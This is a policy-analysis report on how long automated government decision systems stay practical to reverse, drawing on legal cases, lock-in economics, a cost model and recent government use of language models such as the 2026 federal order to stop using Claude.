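|---|---|
| Whether to use a computer where the law allows one | The chief executive |
| The decision tree | The chief executive, a week after publishing the new version |
| Extra sections under which a computer may act | The minister, unless either house of parliament objects |
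| The budget method | The minister, with the agreement of the states and territories |
| The four sections listed in the law | Parliament |

The chief executive can switch a program off without anyone's permission, because the law permits automation but does not require it. Changing the budget method will be harder, since one state that benefits from the existing formula could hold out for concessions. The department intends to review the planning rules regularly and amend them as it learns. Most Australian regulations expire after ten years unless the government renews them, but those made under the NDIS Act are exempt.

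The government must also commission an independent review of the 2026 law's effects, including on appeals, to begin by October 2027. By then some participants will have been on calculated budgets for about six months. That may be too early to see how a five-year plan works out, but the new method will still be fairly easy to change because few people will have moved to it.

Changing the law does not always change what happens to people. In a 2025 report subtitled "when the law is changed but the system isn't" (cited by Brennan and colleagues), the Commonwealth Ombudsman found that Australia's employment department had unlawfully cancelled jobseekers' payments through an automated system.

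### When judges leave an unlawful rule in force

An American judge who finds a federal agency's rule unlawful normally cancels it. The judge can instead send it back to the agency for repair and leave it in force in the meantime, which lawyers call remand without vacatur. In *Allied-Signal v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1993), a federal appeals court said the choice depends on how serious the agency's error is and how much disruption cancelling the rule would cause.

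The case concerned annual fees that the commission charged companies with nuclear licences. The court found that the commission had not explained its fees properly, but left them in place. Cancelling them would have forced the commission to refund a year of fees, and it might not have been able to charge them again under a corrected rule.

Replacing a rule that a court has found unlawful can take years. In July 2008 the same court struck down a federal rule on air pollution that crosses state lines. In December it changed the remedy and left the rule in force until the Environmental Protection Agency could replace it. The replacement took effect six years later, in January 2015.

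The question about disruption favors keeping a rule that is older and that more people depend on. In a benefit program's first month, a judge could cancel its rule and staff could return to the old forms. Ten years later, when a million people receive payments through the program and nobody remembers the old method, cancelling the rule would cause far more harm. An agency that never built a fallback therefore has a better argument for keeping an unlawful rule than one that did.

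However, judges cannot sensibly ignore the disruption that striking down a rule can cause. After a judge barred Arkansas's home-care algorithm, for example, the backlog of applications grew for months. A judge can reduce the agency's incentive to delay by leaving an unlawful rule in force only until a fixed date. The best-known American examples of unlawful rules left in force concern fees and pollution, so it is unclear how often courts would do the same for a benefits algorithm.

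### Universal credit and the early payday

A government can also defend a rule in court by pointing out that its computer systems are built around that rule. The British government tried this defence for universal credit, a monthly benefit for people with low incomes. Software calculates the benefit from wages that employers report to the tax authority, and counts each wage in the monthly period when the person receives it.

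Danielle Johnson and three other single mothers were paid monthly, close to the end of their benefit periods. If payday fell on a weekend, the employer paid early, and two salaries landed in the same period. For example, an invented claimant, Asha, earns £1,200 a month and can receive at most £1,500 a month in benefit. She loses 60p of benefit for every pound she earns above £200.

| | First month | Second month | Total benefit |
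|---|---|---|---|
| One salary in each period | £1,500 − 0.6 × £1,000 = £900 | £900 | £1,800 |
| Both salaries in the first period | £1,500 − 0.6 × £2,200 = £180 | £1,500 | £1,680 |

Asha's job and salary have not changed, but she loses £120 because she could use her £200 allowance only once. She also has to get through a month on £180 of benefit, because the missing money does not arrive until the next month.

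The government argued that universal credit depended on automation, and that building exceptions into the system would be costly and difficult. In June 2020, in *Secretary of State for Work and Pensions v Johnson*, the Court of Appeal accepted the government's reading of the regulations. But it ruled that the failure to solve this problem was irrational, which is very hard for a claimant to prove in English law. The problem was narrow and predictable, it hurt working people whom the benefit was meant to encourage, and solving it would not have undermined the rest of the scheme.

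Universal credit had been in use since 2013, but the government changed the regulations that November, less than five months after the ruling, so that officials could move a salary to the neighbouring period. This speed suggests that the main obstacle had been the government's unwillingness to make the change rather than the software, although officials may have started work before they lost.

The argument from automation sometimes succeeds. Sharon Pantellerisco worked enough hours to escape a cap on her benefits, but her employer paid her every four weeks instead of every month. In 11 months out of 12, the software counted only one four-week wage, which made her earnings look too low to escape the cap. In 2021 the Court of Appeal ruled against her, finding that ministers could reasonably choose a simple monthly calculation. *Johnson* therefore protects people from a narrow defect that the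 government could easily repair, but helps them much less against a basic design choice.

### Old systems under the EU's AI Act

New laws often exempt systems that are already in use, at least temporarily. The EU's AI Act sets strict requirements for "high-risk" AI, which includes systems that assess people for public benefits, credit or visas. These requirements were due to take effect in August 2026, but an amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for most such uses. For AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, they take effect on 2 August 2028.

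| System for benefits, credit or migration | When the duties apply |
|---|---|
| New from 2 December 2027 | Immediately |
| Older, intended for public authorities | After a significant change in design, and by 2 August 2030 at the latest |
| Older, for private use only | Only after a significant change in design |

The 2030 deadline comes from the original Act, and the European Commission's proposal for the amendment kept it. The original Act also gives AI components of the EU's large border and police databases, including the Entry/Exit System and ETIAS, until the end of 2030 to comply if they are in use before August 2027.

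A benefits office that launches a risk score on 1 December 2027 will have two years and eight months to comply, but one that launches a day later will have to comply immediately. The postponement also gave public bodies 16 more months to launch systems that qualify for the longer deadline.

The exemption also discourages improvement. Suppose an office finds in 2028 that its old score is unfair to single parents. A small adjustment might leave the exemption intact, but a thorough redesign would make the strict duties apply before 2030. The office may so choose the adjustment even if a redesign would be better for the people affected. In 2030 the incentive changes, because the office will have to pay for compliance anyway and can compare that cost with the price of a replacement.

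The Act does not cover many of the oldest procedures, because its definition of AI excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. Most tax and benefit systems from before the 2010s are of this kind.

### Class actions and appeals that suspend a decision

Through judicial review, courts have forced governments to stop automated procedures such as the Dutch fraud detection system SyRI and Poland's profiling of the unemployed. Such a ruling can remove a rule for everyone at once, but it does not supply a replacement, as the Dutch box 3 tax on savings shows.

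Class actions work mainly by making mistakes more expensive for the agency. If a wrong decision costs each person $400 and a lawyer charges $5,000, hardly anyone will sue. If 10,000 people sue together, the agency faces a $4 million claim, and correcting the error may become the cheaper choice. Compensation usually arrives long after the harm, but other agencies can see how much the mistake cost.

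Some appeals suspend a decision before it takes effect. Under the rules of Medicaid, the US health program for people with low incomes, a state must generally give notice before cutting someone's care. If the person asks for a hearing before the cut takes effect, the care normally continues until the hearing is decided.

Suppose a program wrongly cuts Luis's care by $300 a month and a hearing takes four months. If the cut takes effect during the appeal, he loses $1,200 worth of care, and paying him later cannot replace the help he needed to get out of bed. Suspending the cut until the appeal is decided prevents this loss and leaves the state with nothing to repay. It also gives the state a reason to find the fault quickly, because the state pays for the care during every appeal.

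Suspending a decision during an appeal helps only people who appeal in time, and those who lose may have to repay the cost of care they received in the meantime. It does little for new applicants, who have no existing care to continue.

### Which legal forms lengthen the reversal window?

Legal rules can extend the period in which an automated procedure is practical to reverse by making reversal less expensive or by making the agency bear more of the consequences of its mistakes. Rules with the opposite effects shorten that period.

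| Legal form | Reversal it mainly affects | Effect on the window |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to automate, without a duty to do so | Switching the system off | Lengthens it |
| A method that several governments must agree to change | Changing the rule | Shortens it |
| A tribunal that can alter a decision itself | Correcting past decisions | Lengthens it |
| A clause that keeps decisions valid despite a breach | Correcting past decisions | Shortens it |
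| A judge's power to spare a rule because of disruption | Switching off, changing the rule | Shortens it as dependence grows |
| An exemption that ends when the design changes | Changing the rule | Shortens it until the exemption expires |
| Appeals that suspend a decision | Changing the rule, correcting decisions | Lengthens it |
| Judicial review and class actions | All except restoring an alternative | Can reopen a closed window |

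These effects follow from how the laws work, but nobody appears to have measured them by comparing similar procedures under different laws. The NDIS cannot provide such a comparison until people start receiving calculated budgets in 2027.

Of these forms, suspension on appeal probably does the most to keep errors correctable, because it applies from the first wrong decision and doesn't require a judge to find the whole system unlawful. A validity clause is easiest to justify for payments, where reopening correct decisions would hurt the people who received them. It is much harder to justify for rejections and debts, and a parliament could limit the clause to decisions in the person's favour.

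## How can the length of the reversal window be estimated?

An agency can estimate its reversal window by calculating how fast the cost of a reversal grows and when it will exceed the benefit. The calculation is easy, but hardly any agency publishes the figures needed for it. Documented cases give rough limits instead, and most show only that a window was still open on a certain date.

### Increasing returns

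A choice has increasing returns if it becomes more rewarding as more people make it. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, showed that chance events can lock an economy into a technology that is not the most efficient. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, gave the example of an island where cars have just arrived and drivers may use either side of the road. If one side happens to get far enough ahead, everyone joins it, and a small reward will no longer persuade a driver to change sides.

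A two-year example shows how Arthur's model works. Northtown buys benefits software in the first year. It values program A at €10 million and program B at €8 million, so it picks A. Southtown buys in the second year. If no other town used either program, it would value B at €10 million and A at €8 million. But each town that already uses A makes A worth €3 million more to the next one, because they can share training and data. Southtown therefore picks A, which is now worth €11 million to it.

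Together the towns gain €21 million. If each earlier user of B would have added €6 million to B's value, the towns would have gained €24 million (€8 million + €16 million) by both choosing B. Neither town made a mistake on its own. Changing course also gets more expensive as more towns choose A. A subsidy of just over €1 million would have persuaded Southtown to choose B, but after ten towns have chosen A, a similar town would need more than €28 million.

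Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, argues that the same process is common in government and distinguishes it from sunk costs, which cannot be recovered. The $52 million that Michigan spent on MiDAS was gone whatever the state did next, so it was no reason to keep the system. Trained staff and working data links are different because they remain useful, and the state would have to pay for them again under another system.

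The economists Liebowitz and Margolis object that markets usually prevent avoidable mistakes of this kind, because investors will back an option that is better in the long run. Pierson replies that this protection is weak in politics. No competitor takes over a badly run benefits office, and a minister who bears the burden of a change today may leave its benefits to a successor.

### What is it worth to keep a way back?

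Option value is what someone gains by keeping a choice open until they know more. Arrow and Fisher developed the idea in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) for environmental decisions, such as whether to build on wild land that nobody could restore afterwards.

Suppose a benefits office that has started using new software could save €4 million a year for two years by dismissing its claims staff. There is a 30% chance that the software will prove faulty at the end of the first year. If it does, the office will lose €20 million in the second year unless it has kept the staff, who could return to making decisions manually.

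| Choice | Expected gain over two years |
|---|---|
| Dismiss the staff now | €4m + €4m − 0.3 × €20m = €2m |
| Keep the staff for both years | €0 |
| Keep the staff for a year, then dismiss them if the software works | 0.7 × €4m = €2.8m |

An office that considered only the first two choices would dismiss its staff. Waiting a year is better by €0.8 million, even though the office gives up a year of savings.

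Economists have measured this advantage in two ways. Arrow and Fisher's measure is the value of the information to an office that has kept its staff, which is €2.8 million here. Dixit and Pindyck's 1994 book *Investment Under Uncertainty* measures how much the best available plan improves when waiting is allowed, which is €0.8 million. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, concluded that the two measures are equivalent. OECD's *Quasi-option value* cites a later proof by Traeger that they are related but distinct, and the different figures in this example are consistent with that proof. The smaller figure is how much more an office could spend on keeping its staff for the year.

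Waiting is useful only if the office learns from it. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) recommend adopting risky technologies gradually while society learns about the dangers. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) objects that some harms may appear only in use, so nobody would learn about them by waiting.

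In a simplified version of Gans's model, an office considers using software for up to two years. The software gains the office €1 million a year if it is harmless and costs it €2 million a year if it is harmful, and only a year of use will show which. If the office can switch the software off after the first year, launching it pays on average as long as the chance of harm is below 50%. If the office must keep it for the second year, the chance must be below 33%. Being able to switch software off can therefore justify launching riskier software.

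A pilot is a cheaper way to learn. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) models companies' decisions and finds that a pilot is better than waiting only if what the organisation learns is worth more than the pilot costs. Its author works at a venture capital firm. Pilots can also mislead, as the one for British housing benefit did.

### A simple model of the window

These ideas can be combined in a formula for one kind of reversal, restoring manual decisions after t years:

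C(t) = F + a·t + S(1 − e^(−d·t))

- C(t) is the cost of the reversal.
- F is the fixed cost, such as new forms and offices, which is the same in any year.
- a is the yearly growth in cost as other systems connect to the software.
- S is the cost of rebuilding the whole capacity to decide cases by hand.
- d is the speed at which the agency loses that capacity, and e is the mathematical constant 2.718.

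The window closes when C(t) exceeds B, the agency's benefit from the reversal. As an invented example, suppose F = 10, a = 4, S = 30, d = 0.4 and B = 60, with amounts in millions of euros. A d of 0.4 means that the agency loses about a third of its remaining capacity each year.

| Years after launch | Fixed cost | Connections | Staff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 10 | 4 | 9.9 | 23.9 |
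| 2 | 10 | 8 | 16.5 | 34.5 |
| 4 | 10 | 16 | 23.9 | 49.9 |
| 5.75 | 10 | 23 | 27.0 | 60.0 |
| 8 | 10 | 32 | 28.8 | 70.8 |

The window closes after about five years and nine months. Staff losses cause most of the increase at first, and connections cause most of it later.

If connections grow twice as fast and staff capacity disappears twice as fast, the reversal window halves to just under 2.9 years. Doubling only the growth rate of connections shortens it to about 3.5 years. Doubling only the speed of staff loss shortens it much less, to 5.1 years, because most of the capacity would have gone by then anyway.

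The result depends heavily on B. The window closes after 2.6 years if the reversal is worth €40 million to the agency, and after 10.1 years if it is worth €80 million. An agency that misjudges this benefit by a third can therefore misjudge the window by several years.

### Is there time to notice, prove and decide?

A window is useful only if people can notice the harm, prove it and get a decision before the window closes. Pittsburgh's crime prediction program ended 34 or 40 months after its launch, depending on which end date is right. Both dates fall within a window of five years and nine months. If the window is just under 2.9 years, or about 34 and a half months, the earlier date falls two weeks before it closes and the later one more than five months after.

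Most of the time before a system is stopped can go on either finding the problem or acting on it. Oregon's child-protection pilot had been running for four years when a critical news story appeared, and the decision to stop it took two weeks. Government lawyers had pointed out the main defect in Australia's Robodebt scheme before launch, so almost all of its four years went on getting the government to act. Better monitoring would have helped in Oregon but would probably have made little difference to Robodebt.

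The time needed to notice harm may also depend on the cost of switching suppliers. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, model a supplier of AI and a customer who decides how closely to monitor it. A customer who cannot credibly threaten to leave gains less from finding a fault, and so monitors less. The supplier is then less likely to be caught, and so does less to prevent harm. In their example, which uses invented inputs, cutting the switching cost from 9 to 1 roughly triples the monitoring and reduces the chance of harm from 37% to 27%. If real agencies behave like this, finding a fault takes longer as the reversal window closes.

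### Redress is not a switching cost

An agency owes people redress whether or not it keeps the software, so the formula leaves it out.

Officials may still count the money owed for past mistakes against a reversal if switching the system off looks like an admission of error. Suppose an agency owes €40 million for past mistakes. It expects a 30% chance of having to pay if it keeps the system and denies any fault, but it will certainly have to pay if it switches the system off. Switching it off therefore raises the expected bill from €12 million to €40 million. An official who counts the extra €28 million against the reversal will act as if B were €32 million instead of €60 million, so for that official the window closes after about one year and nine months.

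Embarrassment can have a similar effect without any money at stake. *Lock-in and Its Influence on the Project Performance of Large-Scale Transportation Infrastructure* (Cantarelli, Flyvbjerg and colleagues, 2010) describes how decision-makers may continue a failing project to avoid publicly admitting a personal failure. The researchers call this over-commitment "lock-in" too, although it can occur when switching would be cheap.

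### What the cases suggest

Each completed reversal gives a minimum length for the window, because the government was still willing to pay for the reversal on that date. Bristol's council dropped its risk ratings after almost six years, so its window for switching them off was at least that long and may have been much longer. Maximums are harder to find because governments seldom announce that they have decided a reversal would cost too much.

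| Type of procedure | Reversal | Cases, with age at the time | Cautious range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selects people for checks or raises debts | Switching it off | MiDAS (2 years), Robodebt (4), Bristol and SyRI (about 6) | Open for at least 2 to 6 years |
| Replaces caseworkers' judgment | Restoring a working alternative | Arkansas (2½ years), Indiana (3) | Open for about 3 years or more, if experienced staff remain |
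| Takes over the work without a fallback | Restoring a working alternative | Denmark's EFI (2 years) | Slow and expensive from launch |
| Calculates payments | Changing a narrow rule | Universal credit (7 years) | Open for at least 7 years |
| Taxes people under a long-standing rule | Changing the basic rule | Box 3 (20 years) | Slow by year 20, perhaps much earlier |
| Supplies a score that a whole market uses | Restoring a working alternative | Classic FICO (over 15 years) | Slow by year 15 to 20, perhaps much earlier |

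Each range comes from one to four cases, nearly all of which became known because something went wrong. The minimums go up to seven years, and the clearest signs of difficulty in old systems appear after 15 or more, so the cases do not show when in between the difficulty began. Even the Dutch tax authorities and the American mortgage regulator kept paying for change, so their windows had not strictly closed. Correcting past decisions has no comparable range, because it starts getting harder with the first wrong decision.

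Two systems of the same type can also have very different histories. Oregon dropped its child-protection score soon after the news story, but Allegheny County in Pennsylvania has used a similar one since 2016. Dedyaev tracked six features and reports that two rounds of commissioned evaluation, an academic audit, a journalistic investigation and federal civil-rights scrutiny did not change any of them. The county may be locked in, or it may simply think the score works.

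### Where the model goes wrong

Real costs often rise in jumps. Indiana moved most of its claims staff to a contractor in one month. If the agency in the example lost all its manual capacity on launch day, the cost of restoring it would start at €40 million instead of €10 million. With a benefit of €60 million, the window would still last five years. But if the benefit were €35 million, there would be no window, when it would otherwise have lasted two years. *Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression* (2026), a model of how people's abilities change when they rely on AI, also includes a threshold beyond which capacity collapses suddenly.

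Costs can also fall. When a contract ends, as Bristol's did, the agency can leave without paying a penalty, which may briefly reopen a reversal window that the formula shows as closed.

The starting date is uncertain too, because commitment can come before launch. Cantarelli and colleagues distinguish the formal decision to build a project from the earlier moment when politicians actually commit to it. The Dutch government put the Betuweroute, a freight railway from Rotterdam, into its plans in 1990, six years before the final decision to build it, and never seriously considered several of the alternatives. An agency that has already promised savings to the finance ministry may have used up part of its reversal window before the software processes its first claim.

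The benefit B changes with politics. Suppose the €60 million would arrive evenly over ten years, and the minister expects to leave office in two. If she counts only the €12 million that will arrive while she is in office, the window closes for her within about seven weeks of launch. A scandal can raise B and keep the window open longer.

A change of government does not necessarily make reversal easier. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (2026) argues that new leaders may inherit an AI-based administration, learn how it works and exploit it. They would then have less reason to dismantle it than the people who criticised it from opposition.

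B can also fall because the software improves. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) shows that once AI does a task more cheaply than a person, even after allowing for risk, an organisation has no financial reason to go back, even if switching costs nothing. The proof assumes human costs stay the same and AI costs never rise. Under these assumptions, the window for restoring manual work would close even without lock-in.

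### Which data would improve the estimate?

A few of the inputs can already be estimated roughly. The IRS lost about 30% of its workforce in a year, which corresponds to a d of 0.36 if each employee accounted for an equal share of the agency's capacity. The true value is probably higher for audits, where the losses were larger. But the IRS's staff losses, Indiana's hiring costs and a Dutch estimate of lost revenue come from different systems, so combining them would not give the window for any real system.

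An agency could make a much better estimate if it recorded:

- how many other systems use its data or decisions each year, and what it would cost to change each connection
- how many employees can still decide cases by hand
- its successive estimates of what a replacement would cost
- when its contracts end and what it would have to pay to leave early
- the dates of the first internal warning, the first public warning, the first solid proof and the decision to act
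- what each completed reversal cost, including the quiet ones
- which reversals it considered and rejected, and why.

Rejected reversals would be especially useful because they could supply the missing maximums. Even for completed reversals, Johnson and colleagues found that relatively few owners publicly explained why they had abandoned an algorithm, and they suspect that some had financial reasons they never mentioned. Without those reasons, researchers can see that a reversal was worthwhile for the owner but not by how much.

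## Does more capable AI shorten or lengthen the reversal window?

More capable AI probably makes it easier to replace one piece of software with another and harder to go back to decisions made by people. The best evidence for the first effect comes from 2026, when the US president ordered federal agencies to stop using one company's language models and several agencies stopped within days. The second effect is mostly inferred from older systems.

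### What governments use language models for

The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, gives asylum caseworkers two AI tools. One summarises an applicant's interview transcript. The other searches policy documents about the applicant's home country and summarises what it finds, according to the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025). Alsherif and Deen (2026), in *AI in Asylum Decisions*, report that both run on OpenAI's GPT-4o model. The Home Office finished rolling out the search tool in July 2025 and introduced the summary tool in April 2026.

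Caseworkers decide asylum claims, and the responsible minister said in a written answer to parliament, *Asylum* (Norris, 2026), that they cannot use the summary tool to do so. But they may base their decisions on what the tool wrote. EIN, an immigration law website, describes a legal opinion that objects to this because both tools write new text instead of just indexing the evidence. Suppose Samira mentions on page 31 of her interview that the police came to her brother's shop looking for her. If the summary omits this and the caseworker does not read page 31, he may conclude that nobody is looking for her. Whether the tool largely settles decisions therefore depends on how often caseworkers go back to the transcript.

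In the pilot, specialists checked every summary before a caseworker saw it and removed 9% as inaccurate or incomplete. According to another ministerial answer, Parallel Parliament's *Asylum*, 23% of users were not fully confident in the summaries they received, even though these had passed the check. Without the check, the same error rate would mean that 90 of every 1,000 summaries reached caseworkers with a fault, though the Home Office may have improved the tool since.

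In six US states, private companies use AI to review whether certain treatments are medically necessary before Medicare, the public health insurance mainly for people over 65, pays for them. The pilot began on 1 January 2026, according to *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare. Doctors can ask for approval in advance, or treat the patient first and have the claim reviewed before Medicare pays. A licensed clinician must review every refusal before the company issues it, according to *The WISeR Model*, a guide from the billing firm Ensemble. Software can presumably approve treatments without a clinician.

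The law firm Jones Day explains in *Coming January 2026 CMS Launches AI Program to Screen Prior Authorization Requests* (2025) that the companies earn a share of the spending they prevent. If the share were 10%, a company would earn $600 by refusing a $6,000 operation and nothing by approving it. Another law firm, DLA Piper (2026), notes that a doctor can appeal a refusal only after performing the treatment and submitting a claim. If the doctor will not risk going unpaid, the patient gets neither the treatment nor an appeal, so a wrong refusal may never appear in appeal statistics.

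WISeR should still be fairly easy to switch off. It ends on 31 December 2031 unless the government extends it, and Medicare goes on paying claims without it in the rest of the country. A bill introduced in December 2025 would ban it sooner.

An AI agent is a language model that can use other programs and carry out a series of steps on its own. American military staff have built agents to search large amounts of data. An agent could also process a benefit claim from start to finish, but the known civilian uses are more modest. FedScoop's *NASA chatbots, Treasury coding, OPM drafting* reviewed the lists of AI uses that 20 federal agencies published for 2025. Roughly half mentioned Claude, Anthropic's language model, and the article's examples include writing code and drafting and summarising documents. In none of these examples does the model make the final decision about what a person is entitled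 to.

### The order to stop using Claude

On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and similar users six months to do so. The Pentagon had wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also declared the company a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems.

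The courts disagreed about the order. A federal judge in California suspended the measures on 26 March. On 27 August she ruled most of them unlawful because the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in a separate case about a different law (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026).

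The Pentagon could therefore keep removing Claude, while civilian agencies could use it again. GSA, the agency that buys technology for the rest of the government, restored Claude to its platforms after the March ruling. Will (2026) reports in *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month* that GSA was still offering Claude to agencies for $1 per user in September.

| User | Use of Claude | Replacement | Time after the order |
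|---|---|---|---|
| Office of Personnel Management | Summaries, drafts and decision support, still being tested | None reported | Blocked the same day |
| Treasury | Writing code (about 100 engineers) | Tools from OpenAI and Google | About a week |
| State Department | Internal chatbot with thousands of users | An older OpenAI model | Less than two weeks |
| Pentagon, classified systems | Intelligence analysis and targeting, among others | Models from several companies | About seven months |

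These are some of the better documented cases, and other agencies moved more slowly. FedScoop reported that, by late March, Anthropic knew of six agencies that had stopped using its technology and ten more that still had contracts or used it through other companies.

The mortgage regulator FHFA was among the quickest. Within days, its director announced that the agency, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac were dropping Anthropic's products (Free Malaysia Today's *US state department switches to OpenAI, phasing out Anthropic* (2026)). The same organisations took twelve years to let lenders use a different credit score. Dropping Anthropic's products was easier, presumably because lenders, insurers and investors didn't need to know which chatbot Fannie Mae's employees used.

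### Why some agencies needed days and the Pentagon months

The State Department designed its chatbot, StateChat, to work with more than one model. A program like this sends the user's question to a model and displays the reply, so replacing the model mainly means sending the question to a different one. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* estimates that the swap would take minutes, even on a classified network, but that retraining the people who rely on the model would take much longer.

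The quick replacement gave StateChat a model with older training data. The new model's data ended in May 2024, while the old one's ran to June 2025, according to Nextgov/FCW's *State offloads Claude as underpinning model in flagship StateChat* (2026). This may hardly matter for drafting emails, but in a benefits office, a model whose training data ends 13 months earlier might apply a rule that parliament has since changed, unless the office gives it the current law with each case.

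At the Pentagon, Claude had become part of other software. Palantir's Maven, a system for intelligence analysis and targeting, contained instructions and automated tasks that developers had built with Anthropic's coding tool. Palantir would have to rebuild parts of Maven, according to a Reuters report in March (Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026)). The head of one contractor said certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. Some staff went back to searching data with Excel, and others deliberately delayed because they expected the dispute to end.

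The senior official Emil Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models by September, and that Maven's had moved months earlier (Vincent (2026), *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). In early October the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools (Prensa Libre (2026), *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*). That was about a month after the Pentagon's own 180-day deadline, but far sooner than the contractor had feared. Michael called the transition "great", though he had written the memo that justified removing Anthropic. He admitted that relying on a single model had been a mistake.

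The Pentagon's experience suggests that reliance on a language model can build up quickly. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude only since 2024, yet replacing it took seven months and a direct order from the president. Seven months is still very short compared with the decades the IRS has spent on its master file.

The order did not test whether an agency can return to human decisions. Most users in the table replaced one model with another, and a Pentagon official described the temporary return to Excel as part of a wasteful change.

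It also did not test how easily an agency can replace a model that decides cases. Suppose a benefits office runs its old and new models on 10,000 past claims, and the outcomes differ for 3% of them. Staff then have to examine 300 claims to find out which model was right. At an hour each, this takes one person about eight weeks. The office could skip the comparison and switch in an afternoon, but then some claimants would get a different decision from people in the same circumstances who applied earlier.

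### More decisions, and less time to check them

The main reason to expect a shorter reversal window is that an office can quickly apply a capable model to new work. A program with fixed rules for housing benefit cannot assess a disability claim until somebody writes new rules. A language model can read both kinds of claim, so an office could extend it to ten benefits in the time once needed to automate one. An office that moves this fast may close claims departments before anyone knows how well the model works.

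Mistakes can then pile up faster even if the model makes relatively few of them.

| | Program for one benefit | Model for ten benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions per month | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| Error rate | 5% | 1% |
| Wrong decisions per month | 100 | 200 |
| Wrong decisions after a year | 1,200 | 2,400 |

In this invented example the model is five times as accurate, but after a year the agency has twice as many decisions to correct. That is not a reason to avoid the model, because people deciding the same 20,000 claims with an error rate of 5% would have made 1,000 mistakes a month. The model's mistakes may also be easier to find, because many of them will share a cause, as the Robodebt debts did, while 50 caseworkers make mistakes for many different reasons.

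More capable models also make checking less attractive. Suppose a transcript takes 50 minutes to read and its summary takes ten. A caseworker who compares every summary with the transcript saves no time. If she compares one in ten, she still saves an average of 35 minutes per case. At the pilot's error rate of 9%, checking 100 of 1,000 summaries would find about nine faulty ones. That is enough to show the tool has a problem, but about 81 other faulty summaries would remain in people's files.

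Asking the model for its reasons does not solve this, because those reasons are also generated text and may not describe how it reached its answer. Changing suppliers does not solve it either. In the Anthropic case, the US government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

A more capable model is not necessarily easier to supervise. A reviewer soon learns to be careful with a tool that gets one case in ten wrong, but if it gets only one in 1,000 wrong, she may approve cases for weeks without seeing a mistake, and stop checking. Over time she may also lose the skill to decide cases alone, though the evidence for this kind of loss is still limited.

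### When a supplier retires the model

Companies that offer language models over the internet usually withdraw old versions after a while, and an agency that used one can then no longer run it. This mostly affects the agency's ability to correct past decisions.

Suppose the Home Office refuses Samira's claim in 2026, and a tribunal hears her appeal in 2029, after OpenAI has retired the model that summarised her interview. If the Home Office has kept the summary, her lawyer can compare it with the transcript and point out that the police visit is missing, even without access to the model.

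The model would help researchers find other people with the same problem. With a working copy, they could change one detail of an interview at a time, such as the applicant's nationality or the page on which she mentions the police, and see when the summary leaves something out. They might discover that the model tends to omit facts from the last third of long interviews. Without the model, they can still look for such patterns in stored summaries, but only in cases that already exist.

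The comparison with human officials is only partly reassuring. No one can reproduce exactly how a retired caseworker decided a case, and courts have never required it. But that caseworker handled perhaps a few hundred cases a year, while a retired model may have affected every case in the country.

An agency can avoid the problem by running its own copy of the model. According to the court order, Anthropic cannot alter or shut down a model once it has delivered it to the Pentagon. The model can be updated only by replacing it completely with a newer version that the Pentagon and its cloud providers have tested. The agency would also need to store the instructions, documents and settings used in each case, because a model can answer the same question differently on different occasions.

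The harm from retired models is still mostly a prediction. The large redress cases in Australia, Michigan and the Netherlands involved fixed rules or statistical scores, not language models.

Model retirement also has an advantage, because an agency that has to change models every year or two gets practice at switching and learns what it costs. Hardly any agency with a 40-year-old benefits system has that experience.

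### Can AI rewrite old government software?

AI agents can now rewrite large programs in days or months. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), the programmer Jarred Sumner described moving Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, to the programming language Rust. One engineer supervising Claude converted its roughly 535,000 lines of code in 11 days. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, November 2026) reported that GitHub rebuilt the software behind its coding assistant in about three and a half months. The new version has more than 800,000 lines. One engineer did most of the work with the support of a team, and the AI cost about $120,000. The engineer estimated that the rewrite would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

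If agents could do this for tax and benefit systems, many reversal windows that now look closed would reopen. But writing code is only part of replacing such a system. Here is a hypothetical budget.

| Part of the work | Cost without AI | Cost if AI writes the code |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the new code | €20 million | €2 million |
| Finding undocumented rules and testing | €15 million | €15 million |
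| Running both systems side by side | €10 million | €10 million |
| Training staff | €5 million | €5 million |
| Total | €50 million | €32 million |

Making the code 90% cheaper reduces the total cost by only 36%, but that could still be enough to make the replacement affordable, as it would be if the agency is willing to pay €40 million. If AI also halves the cost of testing and finding the old rules, the total falls to €24.5 million.

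No government has yet clearly shown that this works for a national tax or benefit system. The IRS has used AI to improve some of its new code, but on too small a scale to tell. The Treasury's engineers changed coding tools easily after the Anthropic order, which shows only that government programmers use such tools.

The Dutch box 3 tax would be a good test. A model that could reliably read code written with Cool:Gen, an old programming tool, would ease the staff shortage that delayed the new tax. But it would not help with the banks' data or the political disagreements.

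AI may also create new legacy systems. Agents can produce code much faster than people can read it, so an agency could end up with a million lines that nobody on its staff has understood. A later agent might explain and rewrite the code. The agency would then depend on AI to replace software that AI wrote, which is fine as long as somebody can test whether the result is correct.

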